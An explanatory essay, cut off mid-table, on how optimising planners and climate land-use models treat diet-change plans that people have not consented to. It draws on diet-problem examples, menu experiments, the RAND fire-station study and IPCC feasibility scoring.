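# How AI planners should represent optimal solutions that lack consent

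## What does it mean for a plan to be optimal but lack consent?

A planner is a system that searches for actions that score well on a stated objective and reports them to the people who decide. Planners include a spreadsheet that finds the cheapest nutritious diet and the large computer models behind national climate targets, and AI systems now do the same kind of search. A plan can beat every alternative on the planner's objective even though the people who would have to carry it out or live with it have never agreed to it.

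Suppose a regional government asks a planner for the best way to cut the region's emissions, and the planner recommends halving meat consumption. The calculation may be correct, but nobody in the region has agreed to this, most people there have not heard of it, and it is not clear that the government could agree on their behalf. Whether the planner should drop such an option, rank it first or show it with a warning depends a good deal on what "optimal" and "consent" mean.

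### What "optimal" depends on

Every optimisation has an objective, the quantity that the planner tries to push up or down, and constraints, the conditions that a plan must meet to be considered at all. The optimal plan is the one with the best score among those the constraints allow. Diet has been a textbook example since 1945, when the economist George Stigler asked for the cheapest set of foods that would meet a person's nutrient needs. Wallingford and Masters (2025), in *Least-cost diets to teach optimization and consumer behavior*, work through a version small enough to do by hand. With x servings a day of black beans at $0.36 each and y servings of butternut squash at $0.51, the task is to minimise the cost

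C = 0.36x + 0.51y

subject to at least 18 milligrams of iron (2.71x + 0.98y ≥ 18) and at least 700 micrograms of vitamin A (745y ≥ 700). The answer is 6.30 servings of beans and 0.94 of squash, for $2.75 a day. It is also a starvation diet, with about 878 kilocalories for a woman who needs 2,330. The calculation contains no mistake; it simply contains no requirement for energy. Add that requirement, allow corn flour as a third food, and the optimum becomes 4.82 servings of corn, 1.14 of beans and 0.94 of squash. This costs $2.48, less than before, because corn brings iron along with its calories.

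Early versions of the diet problem set minimums for only a few nutrients, and their solutions consisted of a few foods in extreme quantities. The full classroom version that Wallingford and Masters use has 21 lower bounds and 16 upper bounds, and its solution consists of foods that students can imagine eating. The diet became more palatable as a side effect of better nutritional science, although nobody added taste to the problem. It still describes only what people would choose if nutrients were all they wanted from food.

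A planning problem with two objectives usually has a set of optimal plans, called the Pareto front, instead of a single best plan. No plan in this set can be improved on one objective without doing worse on the other. *Improving Emergency Responsiveness with Management Science* (Green and Kolesar, 2004) describes a model for allocating fire companies in which one parameter sets the balance between a short average travel time for the whole city and equal travel times across its regions. Each setting gives a different allocation, and fire managers used their own judgement to choose among them because the model could not determine how much speed a city should give up for equality.

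In *AI Narrative Breakdown. A Critical Assessment of Power and Promise*, Rehak (2025) concludes from cases like this that choosing the objective and the permitted options is political work that has to come before any optimising. If an AI system calculated that a car-free bicycle city was optimal, people would immediately start arguing about how its designers had modelled the city and whose priorities they had programmed in, and the original dispute would be no closer to a settlement. Rehak seems right about this, but the concession that AI can at best "help calculate example scenarios" understates how useful those scenarios are. Running the search with and without a contested constraint shows how much the constraint worsens the best available plan, as measured by the objective, which is useful to know before arguing about the constraint.

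The regional case has the same structure. Perhaps the government ruled out any change to the local cement works, to protect jobs, before the search began. The cuts then had to come from somewhere else, and the planner found them in diet. The constraints included one group's objection but not another's, so "optimal" already reflects a decision about whose refusal counts.

### Four questions about one plan

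People who argue about a plan like this one tend to merge four questions. Feasibility is whether the plan could be carried out, given physical, economic, social and institutional limits. Acceptance is whether people would go along with it, which is an observed or predicted fact about their behaviour. Consent is whether they have agreed to it, so acceptance alone is not consent. Legitimacy is whether the decider has the right to make the decision, by a procedure or for reasons that those affected can be expected to respect.

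An experiment in a University of Bristol dining hall shows how the four differ. *Dish swap across a weekly menu can deliver health and sustainability gains* (Flynn, Takahashi et al., 2025) starts from a weekly dinner menu of 15 dishes, three on each of five evenings. There are 1,401,400 ways to group the dishes, but the university wants a vegan dish every evening, which leaves 113,400. The researchers asked 70 students to choose between pairs of dishes, used their answers to predict what diners would pick under each possible menu, and scored every menu on carbon footprint and saturated fat with equal weights. They then served one of the ten best. The dishes stayed the same but moved between evenings, which matters because a diner can eat only one of two popular high-carbon dishes served on the same evening. Over two weekly menus, the carbon footprint fell by 30.7% and saturated fat by 6.3%.

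The plan was feasible and required no new recipes. The students apparently went along with it, although the paper's remark that satisfaction did not fall is too generous. On a four-point scale, the average fell from 3.19 to 3.12 for one menu and from 3.34 to 3.04 for the other, and the researchers had only anonymous totals to work with. The students had not agreed to the plan. The researchers deliberately did not tell them about it and briefed the catering staff on what they could disclose. Even the 70 students who supplied preferences did not know that their answers might change the menu. The right to decide lay with the university's caterers, who write the menus anyway and do not ordinarily need diners' permission to move a dish to another day. It is less clear whether that right extends to steering some 300 people towards a goal nobody has mentioned to them.

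Here too, the search treated some people's wishes differently from others'. It removed the 92% of menus that didn't meet the vegans' requirements before scoring any, but represented everyone else's wishes only as forecasts of what they would pick.

In a newer trial, described in the University of Oxford's *Simple menu tweak shown to boost vegetarian choices and cuts carbon* (2026), managers of six English workplace cafeterias replaced one meat dish with a vegetarian one without telling customers. Calories and carbon emissions fell. The missing consent is a little harder to dismiss here than in Bristol because customers lost a meat option. The opposite, consent without acceptance, can also easily happen. For example, a town could vote for meat-free Mondays in its canteens and then eat Monday lunch elsewhere.

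None of this applies directly to halving a region's meat consumption. People would notice a change that large, and it is unknown whether they would accept it. Whether their unwillingness should count as a limit on feasibility is a separate dispute.

### When consent is valid

Medical ethics has worked out the conditions of consent in the most detail. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Informed Consent*, valid consent is informed, voluntary and given by a person with the capacity to decide. Disclosure alone may not make consent informed. *Understanding, Communication, and Consent* holds that a competent person acting voluntarily must also understand what she is authorising. Consent also applies only to a particular act by another person, under a particular description, so a resident who ticks a box for "ambitious climate action" has not thereby agreed to a plan that cuts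 meat by half.

The person consenting must also be entitled to give or refuse permission, and this is the hardest condition to apply to the regional plan. The Stanford entry gives the example of a waiting list for organs. A patient may refuse to wait in line, voluntarily and with full understanding, but the list can still be legitimate because the patient had no claim to the next available organ. Residents presumably have the final say over what they eat themselves, but no single resident can veto farm subsidies or the menus of public canteens, where agreement usually takes the form of a vote that also binds those who lost. "Halve meat consumption" names only an outcome, so it doesn't specify which of these decisions are involved. Residents have nothing definite to consent to until someone specifies whether the plan would use a tax, a ban, a change of subsidy or a request.

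In medicine, a valid refusal requires less than valid consent does. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that a patient's "No" to an intervention in her body often stands even when she lacks the information or the capacity for a valid "Yes". If the same held for diet, a planner could not discount an objection just because the objector had misread the emissions figures. The rule may not carry over completely, since a canteen menu does not intervene in a person's body the way surgery does.

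A substantial intervention without valid consent is also impermissible even if it would help the patient and her doctors recommend it, so in planning terms consent is a constraint rather than something to trade against benefits. But the entry makes an exception where third parties face severe jeopardy. Defenders of the meat plan will invoke this exception because emissions harm people who live elsewhere, and their opponents will answer that what one region eats does not put anyone in severe jeopardy. That disagreement is about harm to others, whereas an argument from the eaters' own health would be paternalistic and need a different defence.

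### Valid models and legitimate models

Operational researchers, who use mathematical models to advise organisations, encountered a version of this problem decades ago. Landry, Banville and Oral (1996), in *Model legitimisation in operational research*, argued that a model has to be legitimate as well as valid before an organisation will accept it. Meinard and Tsoukiàs (2022) develop the distinction in *What is legitimate decision support?* A valid model satisfies the analyst by respecting the relevant theorems and measurements, and the client by answering the client's question in a usable form. Legitimacy concerns everything beyond the analyst and the client, including the organisation, its history and the people whom the decision will affect. Tsoukiàs once helped a large Italian company build a model for evaluating software purchases. The head of IT nearly rejected it as too complicated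 for his staff, but changed his mind when he learned that it ran on a spreadsheet, even though the model was no more valid than before.

Their example of a failure with the wider public is the study of New York's fire service begun in 1968 by the RAND Corporation, a research institute with roots in military planning. Fire alarms in the city had risen from 116,000 in 1963 to 227,000 in 1968, while firefighting resources stayed almost constant. RAND's analysts judged deployments by response time and relied heavily on a simple law that the average distance an engine travels in a region is proportional to √(A/n), where A is the region's area and n is the average number of companies available there. If two regions are the same size, and one has sixteen companies available and the other four, closing one company in each lengthens the average trip by about 3% in the first (√(16/15) ≈ 1.03) and about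 15% in the second (√(4/3) ≈ 1.15). Judged on distance alone, the best places to close companies are therefore those where companies are closest together.

Meinard and Tsoukiàs present the project as a technical success that was socially rejected, with political and trade-union controversy drastically reducing the effect of its recommendations. The history they cite, by Green and Kolesar, only partly supports this. The city closed six companies and moved seven in 1972, and by 1978 it had closed 24 company locations. The firefighters' union and the affected neighbourhoods sued and lost, partly because the analysis behind the closures was so strong. The union did defeat proposals to match the number of companies on duty to the evening peak in alarms. Kolesar worked on the project, which is a reason to discount the history's praise of the analysis more than its list of closures. If this account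 is right, the case is more troubling than Meinard and Tsoukiàs describe, because the city went ahead despite objections from many of the people affected, and the model's validity helped it win in court. A planner that checked only for failed implementation would not have registered the closures as a problem.

"Technically successful" needs a qualification too. Thomson (2012), writing in the trade magazine *Fire Engineering*, quotes the RAND team's own statement that they presumed shorter response times would mean fewer deaths and less damage, without knowing the size of the effect. The team knew that it was using a stand-in. Carter and Ignall (1970), in *A Simulation Model of Fire Department Operations*, list the use of such proxies among the issues they treat. Thomson then maps a later round of cuts, six closures in 2003 and twenty proposed in 2011. On a map of response times they look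 mild. On maps of fires and medical calls, 21 of the 26 fall in or next to the areas with the greatest need, because the city had put its companies where the fires were and those areas therefore had the shortest response times. (RAND had at least compared regions of the same hazard with one another.)

The project's fiercest critics, Wallace and Wallace (2017), argue in *Benign Neglect and Planned Shrinkage* that the cuts of the 1970s set off an epidemic of building fires in poor neighbourhoods. They write as campaigners, and their causal claim remains contested. Thomson's maps show where later cuts fell, so they cannot settle it. Still, the closures were optimal only for response time, but the people who lived with them cared about fires.

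### What would make a recommendation legitimate

Meinard and Tsoukiàs divide theories of legitimacy into procedural ones, based on how a decision is made, and substantive ones, based on the state of affairs it produces. In their illustration, a majority votes to deny a minority access to education and health insurance. That decision might count as legitimate under a procedural theory because the vote was proper, but it would not under a substantive theory because of the result. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Legitimacy* also discusses whether procedure alone can make democratic decisions legitimate or whether their quality matters too. A narrow referendum result in favour of halving meat would divide people in the same way, particularly in a district that depends on cattle for its income.

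Meinard and Tsoukiàs treat each theory as a source of partial justifications rather than choosing one. They consider decision support legitimate if its justification meets two conditions. It must actually convince the people the adviser is dealing with (effectiveness), and the adviser must have built it around an active search for "as many and as diverse counterarguments as possible", including from outsiders and marginalised people (truthfulness). The second condition is meant to prevent the first from rewarding the best manipulator. They apply the test to software that gives judges a risk score for defendants. They object that its makers imposed one definition of fairness without discussion or justification. They don't try to prove the score unfair, because definitions of fairness are incompatible. The same objection would apply to a planner whose designers had decided, without discussion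 or justification, that the pleasure of eating meat has zero value.

This standard for advice is attractive but very demanding. Meinard and Tsoukiàs consider how long an adviser must search, and whether five minutes would be enough. They reply that no justification can be complete, and that an adviser should aim for the best one achievable locally and always be open to revising it. That is sensible, but it gives an adviser no way to tell when to stop searching.

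They are less persuasive on who has to be convinced. They say that a thorough enough search, with an effective defence against everything it finds, will by definition convince everyone. But calling the defence "effective" already assumes that it convinces everyone. A cattle farmer may follow every step of the case for halving meat, find no error, and still refuse, because the objection is not to the reasoning. They also admit they cannot say whether convincing representatives is enough when the people represented remain unconvinced, or how far back through its data and methods an adviser must justify a recommendation.

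Their definition also applies to the advice, not the decision. A planner could meet both conditions with a report that every resident found fair and convincing, and the residents would still not have agreed to eat less meat.

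## How do land-use and climate models represent a change of diet?

A recommendation to halve a region's meat consumption would probably come from an integrated assessment model, which links the economy, energy, land and climate to compare long-term pathways. These models represent eaters mainly as quantities of food, and modellers have three ways of changing those quantities. Most enter the new diet as an input that the model does not explain (an exogenous diet shift). Some enter policies, such as a tax on beef, and calculate how far diets move in response. A few write equations for the motives behind eating habits, so that the model itself produces the change (an endogenous diet shift). The choice matters because a diet that looks cost-effective when modellers enter it as an input may not be achievable through the policies meant to bring it about.

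Modellers usually enter the diet recommended by the EAT-Lancet Commission (2025), an international group of researchers in nutrition, agriculture, sustainability and policy, which published its first version in 2019. For adults eating about 2,400 kilocalories a day, the current version recommends 210 grams of whole grains, 300 of vegetables, 200 of fruit, 75 of legumes, 50 of nuts and 250 of dairy products. It also includes 15 grams a day of beef, pork or lamb, about one portion a week, within a range of 0 to 30 grams a day. The Commission based these figures entirely on health, without environmental criteria. Climate modellers have therefore adopted a target that was set for a different objective, and it happens to score well on theirs.

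### From food demand to land, emissions and prices

*Food matters* (Humpenöder, Popp and colleagues, 2024) describes MAgPIE, a model from the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research that follows the usual sequence. It starts from projections of population and income for each world region. It then uses statistical relationships between income and diet across countries to estimate how many kilocalories people will eat from each of ten food categories, and adds the food they will waste. Livestock products also create demand for feed crops and pasture, and energy policy creates demand for bioenergy crops.

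The model then searches for the cheapest way to supply all of this. In simplified form, it chooses where and how to farm so as to

minimise total cost C, subject to supply of product i ≥ Dᵢ for every product i,

where Dᵢ is the demand for that product. Further constraints cover land, water, trade and the yields that crops could reach in each place. The model can meet a rising demand by converting pasture or forest to cropland, or by investing in technology that raises yields, and it selects the cheaper mix. Emissions follow from the result. Carbon dioxide depends on how much vegetation farmers clear or allow to regrow, nitrous oxide on fertiliser and manure, and methane on the digestion of cattle and sheep, on manure and on rice fields.

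The same calculation produces prices. *A food system transformation pathway reconciles 1.5 °C global warming* (Bodirsky, Beier and colleagues, 2025) also uses MAgPIE and values food at its shadow price, which is how much the minimum total cost would rise if a region had to supply one more unit.

An invented example shows why a change of diet can move prices so much. Suppose a region eats 100 units of grain and 10 units of beef, and each unit of beef takes 8 units of grain as feed. Good land can produce the first 150 units of grain at a cost of 1 each, and poorer land can produce more at 2 each. Demand for grain is 100 + 80 = 180, so the last 30 units come from poor land. The total cost is 150 + 60 = 210, and the shadow price of grain is 2. Now people halve their beef and eat 5 more units of grain instead. Demand falls to 100 + 40 + 5 = 145, so the poor land is no longer needed and the total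 cost falls to 145. The shadow price falls to 1 for everyone, including people who never ate beef. Trees can regrow on the abandoned land and absorb carbon.

The example also shows how little a land-use model accounts for what eaters want. In the textbook diet problem, the foods can vary as long as they meet the nutrient constraints. A land-use model instead treats what people eat as a constraint and minimizes only the cost of supplying it. Lowering the demand for beef relaxes that constraint, which can never raise the minimum cost. A cut in meat is therefore almost certain to look good unless the replacement foods are expensive to grow. The model counts no loss for the 5 units of beef that people in the example no longer eat.

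To study the climate as well, Humpenöder and colleagues couple MAgPIE to REMIND, a model of the economy and the energy system. REMIND supplies a price on greenhouse gases and a demand for bioenergy, and MAgPIE returns the emissions from land and the price of bioenergy. The researchers repeat this exchange five times to bring the two models into balance. A cap on total carbon dioxide emissions determines how high the greenhouse gas price must be.

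### Entering the new diet by hand

Humpenöder and colleagues used the coupled models to compare two pathways that limit warming to about 1.5°C. Both have the same population and a worldwide price on greenhouse gases. In one, diets follow current trends. In the other, every region moves to the EAT-Lancet diet by 2050, which lowers the world's average intake of livestock products from 418 kilocalories a day in 2020 to 172. Eating less meat and milk means fewer cattle and less methane, a gas that warms the climate strongly but lasts only about 12 years in the atmosphere. The diet alone would have made the second pathway cooler, so the researchers let it emit more carbon dioxide, 625 billion tonnes from 2020 instead of 500 billion, to make both pathways peak at 1.56°C in 2045.

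| | Current diet trends | EAT-Lancet diet by 2050 |
|---|---|---|
| Greenhouse gas price in 2030, per tonne | $339 | $146 |
| Greenhouse gas price in 2050, per tonne | $719 | $412 |
| Year of net-zero carbon dioxide emissions | 2043 | 2052 |
| Rise in energy prices, 2020 to 2030 | 122% | 68% |
| Net emissions from land use in 2050, billion tonnes | 5.3 | 1.1 |
| Spending on agricultural products by 2050 | about doubles | about the same as now |

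The 2050 greenhouse gas price is 43% lower with the diet shift. Total carbon removal up to 2050, mostly from burning energy crops and storing the carbon underground, is 39% lower. The diet shift is a single change in the model's inputs, but it involves more than eating less meat. Calorie intake also moves to the level for a healthy weight in every region, so by 2050 nobody in the model is underweight or obese. Methane from cattle and other ruminants accounts for the largest share of the fall in land emissions, so meat and milk probably explain most of the result, though the comparison can't show how much.

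The researchers also had to decide how to use the benefit, and they used all of it to let the energy system cut its emissions more slowly. A government could instead keep the original budget of 500 billion tonnes and accept the higher prices for a better chance of staying below 1.5°C. The extra 125 billion tonnes is slightly more than the difference between the budgets for a 50% and a 67% chance. The model doesn't determine which use is better, and someone asked to give up meat might care whether the sacrifice makes the climate safer or energy cheaper.

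Humpenöder and colleagues state that the diet is an exogenous assumption and that they exclude the costs of making, implementing and monitoring policy. They also state that they exclude any rebound in which people eat more meat because it is cheaper. They describe the result as an increase in feasibility, by which they mean lower prices and less carbon removal, a narrower sense than in the IPCC's feasibility scoring. I am more cautious than they are about the "welfare gain" of 2.8% up to 2050 that they also report.

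 The figure measures total consumption of goods, so it contains no deduction for people who would rather have kept the meat.

Because any single model may have its own errors, Sundiang, Diniz Oliveira and colleagues (2025) ran the diet through ten global economic models, including MAgPIE, in *Bundling measures for food systems transformation*, a study for the 2025 EAT-Lancet Commission. Most modelling teams shifted demand curves so that people want less beef and more lentils at any given price, and markets then settle at new prices. Compared with current trends in 2050, the diet alone cut farming's emissions of methane and nitrous oxide by 29% in the median model, with a range of 16% to 46%. It cut farmland by 7%. Pasture shrinks, but cropland might expand because people eat more vegetables, fruit and nuts.

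Half the models project a rise in the average price paid to farmers and half a fall. Most project that beef will become cheaper and that vegetables, fruit and nuts will become more expensive, but the size of that increase varies widely between models. Sundiang and colleagues attribute part of this uncertainty to the scenario itself, which included little about whether taxes, subsidies or regulations would bring about the new diet.

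They also tested a bundle that combines the diet with higher farm productivity, half as much food waste and climate policy strict enough to limit warming to 1.5°C. The bundle cut the same emissions by 49% and farmland by 17%. It raised producer prices by 10%, compared with 18% for the climate policy alone.

The most useful runs for a dispute about meat are those that remove only the diet from the bundle. Removing it made the emissions cut about 17 percentage points smaller, compared with the 29% cut that the diet achieved by itself. The difference arises because carbon pricing already reduces the number of cattle, so the two measures partly overlap. A government that dropped the diet because nobody had agreed to it would therefore lose less than that 29% if it kept every other measure. It would then rely more on carbon pricing, which also requires agreement.

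*Food systems transformation would reshape global agriculture* (Gibson, Sundiang and colleagues, 2026) presents the newest results from the ten models. The researchers combined the diet with higher productivity and less waste, but added no new climate policy. By 2050 the world's livestock production is worth about $870 billion a year, 60% less than the $2.2 trillion expected on current trends. In the three models that report employment, it is 36% lower in livestock and 17% higher in crops. The researchers treated the recommended amounts of fruit and vegetables as minimums and many of those for animal foods as maximums, so a population that now eats very little meat can eat more until it reaches the maximum.

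Gibson and colleagues describe the change of diet in this scenario as a "costless consumer preference shift". If people's tastes really changed, they would not miss the meat, and it would be correct to count no loss. If their tastes stayed the same and something else forced the change, the loss would be real, but an exogenous run would still count none.

Bodirsky and colleagues make such assumptions easier to inspect by splitting the diet into separate measures. One caps ruminant meat and milk at the recommended intake, and another raises legumes to the recommended level, with cereals and other staples adjusting to keep calories constant. A separate measure halves overweight and obesity, whereas Humpenöder and colleagues removed obesity altogether. The researchers list 15 outcomes, from premature deaths to farm wages, side by side because adding them up would require value judgements. They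 offer the combined pathway as one possible benchmark for a desirable future, which seems the right way to describe any diet that modellers enter by hand.

### Entering policies and calculating the diet

Some of the sharpest criticism of exogenous diets comes from researchers who took part in the ten-model study. Wageningen University & Research's *Focusing only on consumer behaviour can make healthy diets more expensive* (2025) objects that many studies assume consumers will change their habits overnight. "Overnight" is unfair, since the scenarios above phase the diet in by 2050, but the article is right that they don't explain why consumers would change their habits.

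Kuiper, de Lange and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring environmental and distributional impacts of different transition pathways*, put a cause in. They used MAGNET, one of the ten models, which represents the whole world economy as linked markets. Households spend their incomes, firms buy labour, land and materials, and prices adjust until supply matches demand. A tax on beef in such a model reduces beef sales, but it also affects wages, land use and the price of lentils. The researchers entered three kinds of policy for the years 2025 to 2050:

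- information and nudges that shift what consumers choose
- removal of existing taxes on encouraged foods and existing subsidies on discouraged ones
- new taxes on high-emission foods and new subsidies for encouraged ones

The bundle moved diets in the recommended direction but left them far from the target. People still ate three times the recommended amount of red meat, 80% of the recommended fruit and vegetables, and half of the recommended pulses and nuts. With the Commission's current figure of 15 grams of red meat a day, three times the recommendation is 45 grams, well above the upper end of the Commission's range. No single policy brought every part of the diet closer to the recommendations.

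Kuiper and colleagues then entered the full EAT-Lancet diet into MAGNET by hand. The policy bundle changed diets less than this, but it cut emissions from farming and fishing by more, 4 billion tonnes compared with 3 billion. Its taxes on greenhouse gases gave producers a reason to use fewer fossil-based inputs, which a change in consumers' tastes did not. Farming with fewer of these inputs takes more land, so agricultural land grew by 27 million hectares under the bundle, whereas it shrank by 35 million under the hand-entered diet. A planner that ranks plans by a single score would therefore choose the policies if it minimised emissions and the diet shift if it minimised land use.

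Relative to household income, the recommended diet also became about 26% less affordable when everyone switched to it by assumption, but about 2% more affordable under the policy bundle. In the first case, demand for fruit and vegetables outgrew supply, and the diet's cost rose by 26.1% while average income rose by 0.2%. Many of the workers least able to afford this increase were those producing the encouraged foods. Under the policy bundle, subsidies lowered the diet's cost by 4.4%, and income fell by 2.0%.

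This seems to contradict Humpenöder and colleagues, who found that the diet shift kept spending on food at present levels. But they measured what people spend on all agricultural products, whatever their diet, in a scenario where greenhouse gas prices would have doubled that spending without the diet shift. Kuiper and colleagues measured the cost of the recommended diet itself. Both could be right, but the cost of the recommended diet is more relevant to a household that already eats little meat.

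The two groups disagree about which policies would work. Kuiper and colleagues conclude that price incentives can be more effective and fairer than efforts to change consumers' decisions. Humpenöder and colleagues doubt that prices can change diets much, because people keep buying food when prices rise and because published estimates exaggerate how strongly they respond. They do not expect even the greenhouse gas prices in their own pathways to transform diets, and they see more promise in canteens, advertising bans and education. The MAGNET results support each side in part. Taxes and subsidies produced most of the change in low-income regions, while information and nudges had a stronger effect than subsidies elsewhere. If Humpenöder and colleagues are right about the estimates, and MAGNET also exaggerates price responses, the true shortfall would be larger than Kuiper and colleagues found.

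This bundle falls short of the target, but a government could presumably reach it with very high taxes or rationing. Kuiper and colleagues doubt that the additions they discuss, such as higher farm productivity and less waste, would be enough, because people choose food for reasons beyond price and nutrition.

### Calculating the diet from people's motives

An endogenous model tries to represent some of those other reasons. Rajah, Blanz and colleagues (2025), in *An endogenous modelling framework of dietary behavioural change*, describe an early example, which Eker and colleagues built in 2019 into FeliX, a global integrated assessment model. It divides the world's population into meat-eaters and vegetarians. In plain form,

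yearly change in vegetarians = a × meat-eaters − b × vegetarians,

where a is the fraction of meat-eaters who give up meat each year and b is the fraction of vegetarians who return to it. Rajah and colleagues are inconsistent about which of these rates depends on income, but the version that makes sense is that income drives the return to meat. The rate of giving it up then depends on how many extreme weather events people remember, on deaths linked to red meat, and on how common vegetarians already are.

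The example set by vegetarians creates a reinforcing loop. If 1% of meat-eaters become vegetarian each year and 4% of vegetarians switch back, the vegetarian share settles at 1/(1 + 4), or 20%. If the example of those vegetarians raises the first rate from 1% to 2%, the share settles at 2/(2 + 4), or 33%. Climate risk creates a balancing loop, in which eating more meat leads to more warming and more extreme weather, which then lead people to eat less meat.

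FeliX is less suited to a plan for halving meat consumption. Most people who followed such a plan would still eat meat, but less of it, and in FeliX the modellers have to set any change in the average diet within each group as an input. Rajah and colleagues object similarly to models that sort people into fixed lifestyles, because people with green values do not always act on them.

Their own model, FRIDA v2.1, has no such groups. It tracks the world's average demand in kilocalories per person per day, once for all food and once for animal products. Many models make this demand depend on income alone:

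demand per person = starting demand × (income ÷ starting income)^β, with β below 1.

Under this formula people eat more whenever they get richer, though less than proportionally. FRIDA replaces it with a target towards which demand moves gradually, because habits take time to change:

target = the smaller of A and (w₁ × A + w₂ × N + w₃ × P).

A is the amount people can get, given their income and what is available. N is what they would eat if they followed the trend around them, so if consumption has been falling by 1% a year, N is 1% below current demand. P is what they would eat if they followed their personal norms. The weights add up to 1 and are equal at a reference level of income. As people get richer, the weight on A falls and the other two rise, on the theory that meat loses its value as a sign of status once most people can afford it.

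Personal norms have a formula of their own. For animal products, with the median estimates from the model's runs, it is

P = current demand × V^0.974 × R^−0.724 × C^−0.407.

V is the social value of eating animal products, which rises when people eat more of them than they used to. R is current consumption divided by a healthy level, and C is the perceived risk of climate change. A 10% rise in V raises P by about 9.7%, while a 10% rise in C lowers P by about 3.8%. With equal weights, the same rise in C would lower the target by a little over 1%, so social value has much more influence than perceived climate risk in this model.

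The healthy level in R is the EAT-Lancet recommendation, which Rajah and colleagues put at 304 kilocalories of animal products a day. At twice that level, R alone puts P about 39% below current demand. FRIDA therefore also contains the diet that other modellers enter by hand, as the standard by which simulated people judge their own eating. Probably few real people judge themselves this way. The comparison also exaggerates overconsumption, because FRIDA's consumption figures include wasted food and the recommendation does not.

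Climate concern fades in FRIDA even when the climate does not improve, because perceived risk depends on how recent extreme weather compares with what people have come to regard as normal. If extreme events doubled and then stayed at the new level, perceived risk would rise at first and later return towards its starting point.

Rajah and colleagues ran the model 100,000 times with different parameter values. In the median result, demand for animal products rises to 697 kilocalories a day in 2060, falls to 507 by about 2140 and then rises slightly. At the upper end of the 95% range, the later rise is clear, from 777 kilocalories in about 2140 to 856 in 2150. By then, lower consumption has reduced the apparent health risk and people have grown used to the changed climate, so social value and the upward trend dominate again. If income alone drives demand, it reaches roughly 1,140 kilocalories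 by 2150. The effect on warming in 2100 is small, 3.16°C compared with 3.21°C, partly because diet causes only a fraction of total emissions.

These FRIDA runs show how far the exogenous scenarios depart from the diets the model projects without any policy aimed at diets. In 2050, intake of livestock products is down by 59% in Humpenöder and colleagues' scenario, while demand in FRIDA's median run is still rising. The runs do not show what a campaign or a tax could achieve.

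FRIDA's projections warrant caution. From 1980 to 2020, its errors in daily food demand are only about 5% smaller than the income formula's, so the historical record gives little reason to prefer one to the other, although their projections for 2150 differ by a factor of two. The researchers also weighted all completed runs equally, including unlikely ones, so the 95% range is not a forecast with a 95% chance of being right. There is no long record of worldwide climate concern to check C against. The researchers estimated C's influence from food statistics and compared the resulting curve with opinion polls by eye.

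### What a decision-maker can learn from each

For the regional government considering a diet with half as much meat, an exogenous run shows what the change would be worth if it happened. Presenting the result as the effect of a policy would be a mistake, because the 43% cut in greenhouse gas prices assumes full adoption of the diet, which the policies that Kuiper and colleagues tested do not achieve.

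A policy-driven run is more useful for choosing between a tax, a subsidy and a campaign, because it shows how much each might change diets and who would pay. It also gives some evidence of people's unwillingness to change, because if only a very high tax would make them give up beef, they evidently value it highly. An endogenous run can suggest whether diets are already moving in the right direction and whether a change would last once public concern faded.

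Neither exogenous nor policy-driven runs represent whether people agreed to the change. Two regions could halve their meat consumption along identical paths, one after its residents debated the plan and voted for it, the other because its government rationed meat despite residents' protests. An exogenous run would give the same land use, emissions and prices for both, because it starts from the quantities consumed, which are the same. A policy-driven run could distinguish rationing from a tax, but not a tax approved by referendum from an identical tax imposed by decree, because its households respond only to the price.

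An endogenous model comes closer to representing consent, since it has separate terms for what people can afford, what others do and what people think is right. But it still only predicts behaviour, so at best it forecasts acceptance. FRIDA has no variable for whether people have agreed to a plan. The EAT-Lancet Commission counts a voice in decision-making as part of a just food system, but none of the outcomes that Sundiang and colleagues report from the ten models measures whether people had one.

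## Is unwillingness a kind of infeasibility?

Suppose the region could halve its meat consumption but its residents do not want to. An analyst might reject the plan as infeasible, like one that relied on a machine nobody has built. Whether that is a mistake depends on whether unwillingness is a kind of inability. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that reviews climate research for governments, counts public attitudes among the factors that affect an option's feasibility. Some philosophers argue, however, that an obstacle that would disappear if people chose differently does not limit what they are able to do.

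### Potential and feasibility in the IPCC's reports

The IPCC's *Annex I Glossary*, part of the Sixth Assessment Report of 2022, defines three measures of how much an option could cut emissions. The biogeophysical potential is what physics, chemistry and biology allow. The technical potential is what remains given the technologies and practices available. The economic potential is the part of the technical potential whose benefits to society exceed its costs, including harms and benefits to third parties.

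None of these definitions mentions willingness, but two of them can include it. Under the glossary, analysts may account for social considerations in the technical potential when these are "strong barriers". Two analysts could therefore report different technical potentials for the same diet because only one of them considers a taste for beef a strong barrier.

Tastes enter the economic potential as a cost. Suppose that halving meat would avoid 2 million tonnes of emissions a year, worth $150 a tonne in avoided damage, and that supporting farmers would cost $100 million. The net benefit is $200 million, so the plan lies within the economic potential. If residents also lose enjoyment worth $250 million, the plan makes a net loss of $50 million and no longer qualifies. A large enough benefit to other people would make it qualify again, whether or not the residents agreed.

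The IPCC's glossary, *Annex I*, defines feasibility as the potential for an option to be implemented, and names six kinds of factors that affect it: geophysical, environmental-ecological, technological, economic, socio-cultural and institutional. Public support is a socio-cultural factor, as are effects on health and fairness, while support from politicians is an institutional one. Acceptability has its own entry, which defines it as the degree to which the public or politicians favour or reject a policy. The IPCC therefore distinguishes acceptance from feasibility, but counts acceptance among the factors that affect feasibility.

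The IPCC scored individual options on all six dimensions in its chapters on energy, cities, buildings and transport, among others. It didn't score agriculture and land use options because they vary too much. In the chapters with scores, an option gets the same minus sign for low public acceptance as for prohibitive cost.

### How a change of diet gets a feasibility score

Scoring a whole scenario is harder because it combines many changes at different speeds. Brutschin, Pianta and colleagues (2021), in *A multidimensional feasibility evaluation of low-carbon scenarios*, developed the method that the IPCC later adopted. They define feasibility as the degree to which a scenario stays within society's capacity for change in a given period, and they keep it separate from desirability. They therefore drop the ecological dimension, since damage to wildlife or water makes a scenario less desirable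 but no harder to carry out.

The remaining five dimensions together have 24 indicators, most of which measure change per decade. Each indicator has two thresholds. A scenario raises low concern in a given decade if it stays below both, medium concern if it crosses only the first, and high concern if it crosses the second.

| Dimension | Indicator, per decade | Medium concern | High concern |
|---|---|---|---|
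| Economic | Loss of GDP compared with no climate policy | 5% | 10% |
| Technological | Rise in nuclear power's share of electricity | 5 points | 10 points |
| Socio-cultural | Fall in livestock's share of food demand | 0.5 points | 1 point |
| Socio-cultural | Fall in the area of pasture | 5% | 10% |

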